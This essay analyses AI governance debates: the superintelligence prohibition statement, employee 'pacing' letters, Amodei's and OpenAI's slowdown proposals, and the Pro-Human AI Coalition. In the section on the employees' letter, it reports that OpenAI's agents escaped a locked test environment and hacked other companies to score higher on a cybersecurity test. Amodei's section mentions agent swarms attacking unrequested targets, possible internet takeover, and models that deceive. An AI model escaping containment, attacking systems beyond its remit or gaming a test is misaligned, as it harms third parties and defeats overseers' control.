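The signatories fit that description. The scientists include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Those on the right include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once the most senior US military officer. Religious signatories include Moore and Walter Kim, both evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, warned that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations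 of our common humanity".

These people signed as individuals, and Hardin's announcement names no union leader among them, though that doesn't show that unions refused. The AFL-CIO has a programme about bargaining power that would apply whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Signing also commits a public figure to very little, since Bannon and Rice can agree on one sentence and still want different people to enforce it.

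Jon Wolfsthal, another signatory and a former official at the US National Security Council, wrote that the discussion "should not be cast as a struggle between so called doomers and optimists", because AGI is a challenge for everyone.

Five days before the statement appeared, Tran (2025) suggested in *The Age of AI Anxiety* how such an alliance could form. Tran borrows three camps from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain: accelerationists, "safetyists" who fear catastrophe, and sceptics who think AI is a normal technology with serious present harms. Tran thinks quarrels between safetyists and sceptics have often stalled regulation and left accelerationists free to set the agenda. As a remedy, Tran proposes an "unlikely coalition" of people who have little ideology in common but share a stake in the outcome. One of Tran's examples is the United Packinghouse Workers of America, in which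 Black and white workers won better wages in the 1940s after employers had played them off against each other.

California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, gave each of the three camps something by recognising existential risk, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up a fund for public computing. Earlier that year, Bannon had helped organise opposition to the proposed ban on state AI laws, which put him on the same side as the safety groups.

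The institute has since also taken up present harms. In March 2026 it announced on its website a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. A funder who knew only that the institute wanted to prohibit superintelligence would probably not have predicted this partnership.

Organisations rarely announce that they have declined to sign something, so reasons for refusing are harder to find than reasons for joining. One clear example of such reasons comes from a related dispute. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) reports that three days later it published a response in which Dario Amodei warned about authoritarian governments and about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.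 Anthropic also said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. The dispute divides people who otherwise agree, because many critics of the big companies, including Mozilla, want powerful models to be open.

### The employees ask for brakes

The July letter from AI company employees followed an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

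A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. By early August there were 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman in 2023 and now runs his own AI company.

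*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone who thought AI was moving at the right speed could have signed. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz), refers to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

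The employees turned to the government because their companies are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race, each gains by racing if the other slows and falls behind if it slows alone, so both race. A promise to slow down won't solve this unless each company can check that the other is keeping it, and American competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky in any case.

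### Amodei changes his answer on speed

Amodei had long talked about the dangers of AI without wanting to slow it down. In January 2026 he still urged readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way (Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

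Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

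He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying 2023's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them. This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023, but he gives the earlier proposal too little credit, because governments could have used six months to write rules and train inspectors, whatever the models could do.

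His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of models they use internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed testers would check for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners work inside banks. A company would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Michael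 Parekh (2026) summarises the proposal in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

The last element is pacing. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Unlike a computing limit, which holds back careful and careless companies alike, a threshold lets a company move as fast as it can make its models safe. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, points out that a computing limit would also directly reduce demand for chips, so chip makers have less reason to fight a threshold.

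Parekh thinks the powers to block training are close to "a license to train". In 2023, one of Anthropic's founders opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners. A funder who learned Anthropic's position then, and assumed that a company's camp determines its position on such questions, would have been wrong three years later.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the plan. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, rather than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law (The Straits Times 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It also postponed training its next model from November to January. During the delay it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Over 100 employees moved to safety work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei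 seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### OpenAI proposes a ceiling that can rise

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They describe human control as "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want companies to agree on limits and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

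They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, which would help an inspector, but it doesn't directly measure what people are worried about. For instance, a company could train a model to break into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

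The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a limit that companies may raise only after passing a test is still a limit if someone else judges the results. However, Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in the proposal, so the companies might end up judging their own results. OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training its most capable models in September, which shows that it can slow down when it chooses to.

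### What each proposal would stop

The table includes PauseAI's treaty, the clearest current proposal for a pause.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the restriction would end | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (October 2025 statement) | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Pause (PauseAI) | Training of the most powerful general systems | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control | Governments, through a treaty and an international agency |
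| Tools for pacing (July 2026 letter) | Nothing until someone decides to use them | Not specified | The US government would help to build the tools |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Use of a new model to help build its successors | After 60 to 90 days, or 14 under Anthropic's own rule | A new law, or for now Anthropic itself |
| Capability threshold (Amodei) | Models that cross a threshold without matching safeguards | When the safeguards catch up | A government agency |
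| Capability limit (OpenAI) | AI that exceeds people by more than an agreed amount | When developers show that a higher limit is safe | Not specified |

A person could consistently support some of these proposals and oppose others. Amodei wants the waiting period and the threshold but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

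The waiting period is also much weaker than it sounds. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might improve itself. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose they are 80% as productive with it as they would be with the new one. A 60-day wait then sets them back 12 days, and ten generations of models would add up to 120 days. On these figures, the waiting period would provide much less than the "an extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might add, so his plan relies mostly on the threshold. All such forecasts are very uncertain, but the reason for the short delay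 doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

None of the six would do much to help someone who was denied benefits because of faulty software. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, a company could still sell its newest model to a welfare office the day the model was ready.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in 2026, tries to bring people who fear extinction and people who object to corporate power into one organisation. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

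Its co-founders are Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive; Lara Galinsky, its executive director; Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data; Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. The steering committee consists of Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, Ergo Impact, Omidyar Network, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Omidyar Network's head has a practical reason to take part, since he complained in 2024 that groups wanting guardrails were fighting each other.

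The coalition has five workstreams. Members will coordinate policy across states and countries, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and help countries other than the United States and China to work together. They will also test campaign messages and try to create demand for better AI products, but slowing AI down is not one of the workstreams.

*Charting a Third Way for AI*, an essay Tillemann wrote before the launch, calls the choice between unrestricted acceleration and complete shutdown "a false dichotomy". Tillemann once worked on the accelerationist side, leading policy for Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that accelerationists have forgotten how social media companies promised everyone a voice and then made money by harvesting their data. He accuses many of those who fear extinction of fatalism and of neglecting a more immediate danger, "extraction", in which AI companies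 profit from everyone else's knowledge.

Tillemann's charge of fatalism is unfair to his own allies. Aguirre's institute campaigns for a prohibition because it thinks people can still choose. Even the book Tillemann offers as an example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts disaster only if someone builds the technology.

Tillemann is more convincing about legislation. With Project Liberty's support, Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires social media companies to let users take their data elsewhere and to make their platforms work with other services. South Dakota followed, and Virginia's senate voted 40 to 0 for a version that also covers AI. A rule like this limits a company's hold over its customers without slowing research.

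The coalition may find openness harder to agree on. Project Liberty is building open AI infrastructure with partners, so it would benefit if governments and foundations took the coalition's advice. Members who fear catastrophe are likely to object if that infrastructure includes an open frontier model. The coalition's programme uses the word "safe" but doesn't specify who decides what counts as safe.

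The coalition's home page opens with "Big AI has lobbyists" but gives no funding figures. At least two steering committee members, Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, make grants themselves.

### The costs of waiting

Accelerationists object that any delay will lead to deaths. The death of Amodei's own father illustrates their argument, because researchers learned to cure his disease a few years later. If AI will cure most major diseases, as Amodei expects, then every month of delay means that more people will die of diseases it could have cured.

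About 60 million people die each year, so about 20 million would die during the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's model. If earlier AI would have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to roughly 2 million deaths. With some 8 billion people alive today, it would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 4,000. Someone who puts that chance at 10% might easily believe a delay would do this, but Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, who puts it at zero or near zero, would not. Both presumably care about the 2 million people, so they disagree about the risk and about what researchers would do with the extra time.

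The other common objection is that China will not wait. Tillemann replies that China regulates AI strictly and punishes companies that build unsafe systems. That eases the worry about recklessness somewhat, but China could regulate its companies and still overtake a rival that has stopped. Amodei takes the objection more seriously, and wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while pursuing talks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

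### Who designs the slowdown

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, a media scholar who studies technology executives' manifestos, made much the same accusation from the other side of politics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, did delay a share offering that year, citing safety concerns.

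Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Bank examiners have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in may have neither a government mandate nor the threat of fines behind them. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If someone pays them just as well, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic.

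Karpf was writing in September, and the November essay answers part of his criticism. Amodei now wants a law, an agency that can stop a training run, and freedom for the states to go further. He also says companies that obey the new rules should still face lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from its rivals would probably not ask for all of that. The problem of pay remains, though. Karpf's complaint about self-regulation now applies better to OpenAI's proposal, which names no enforcer.

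Sacks and Karpf agree about who gains, but Sacks sides with people who want fewer rules for AI, while Karpf wants the government to write the rules without letting the companies dictate them. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

Amodei hopes that by competing on safety Anthropic will pull other companies up to its standard. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction, considers that standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks Anthropic's success also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Civil society critics therefore have different reasons for distrusting a slowdown designed by the companies. Even if a campaign satisfied Mowshowitz by proposing stricter limits, Karpf might still ask who had written them.

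### Faster or slower is still a choice

When Altman said in July that companies might have to pace AI, Axios still described him as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. By then both parts of "accelerate versus existential dread" applied to the same people. Altman and Amodei run companies that are trying to build more capable AI, but they also warn about what it could do and want some limit on how fast it improves. Even the Trump administration, which had favoured speed, produced an accord on superintelligence. The heads of AI companies signed it, and it recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

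The speed question now matters more because legislators may soon have to vote on it. A union or a church can ignore the quarrel between accelerationists and people who fear extinction, but if Congress considers creating a power to block training runs, both sides will ask such groups for support. Staying neutral is reasonable for an organisation whose members care mainly about surveillance at work. But a bill on frontier models may be the only AI bill that gets a vote that year, and neutral groups will have less say in what else goes into it.

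Omidyar Network may face a harder version of this choice. It bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, hoping to help keep the company true to its mission, and it now sits on a steering committee with the Future of Life Institute. If the institute asked the coalition to support prohibiting superintelligence, Omidyar Network would have to decide whether to back a ban that could stop Anthropic's work, and it could not settle that by calling the two camps a false dichotomy.
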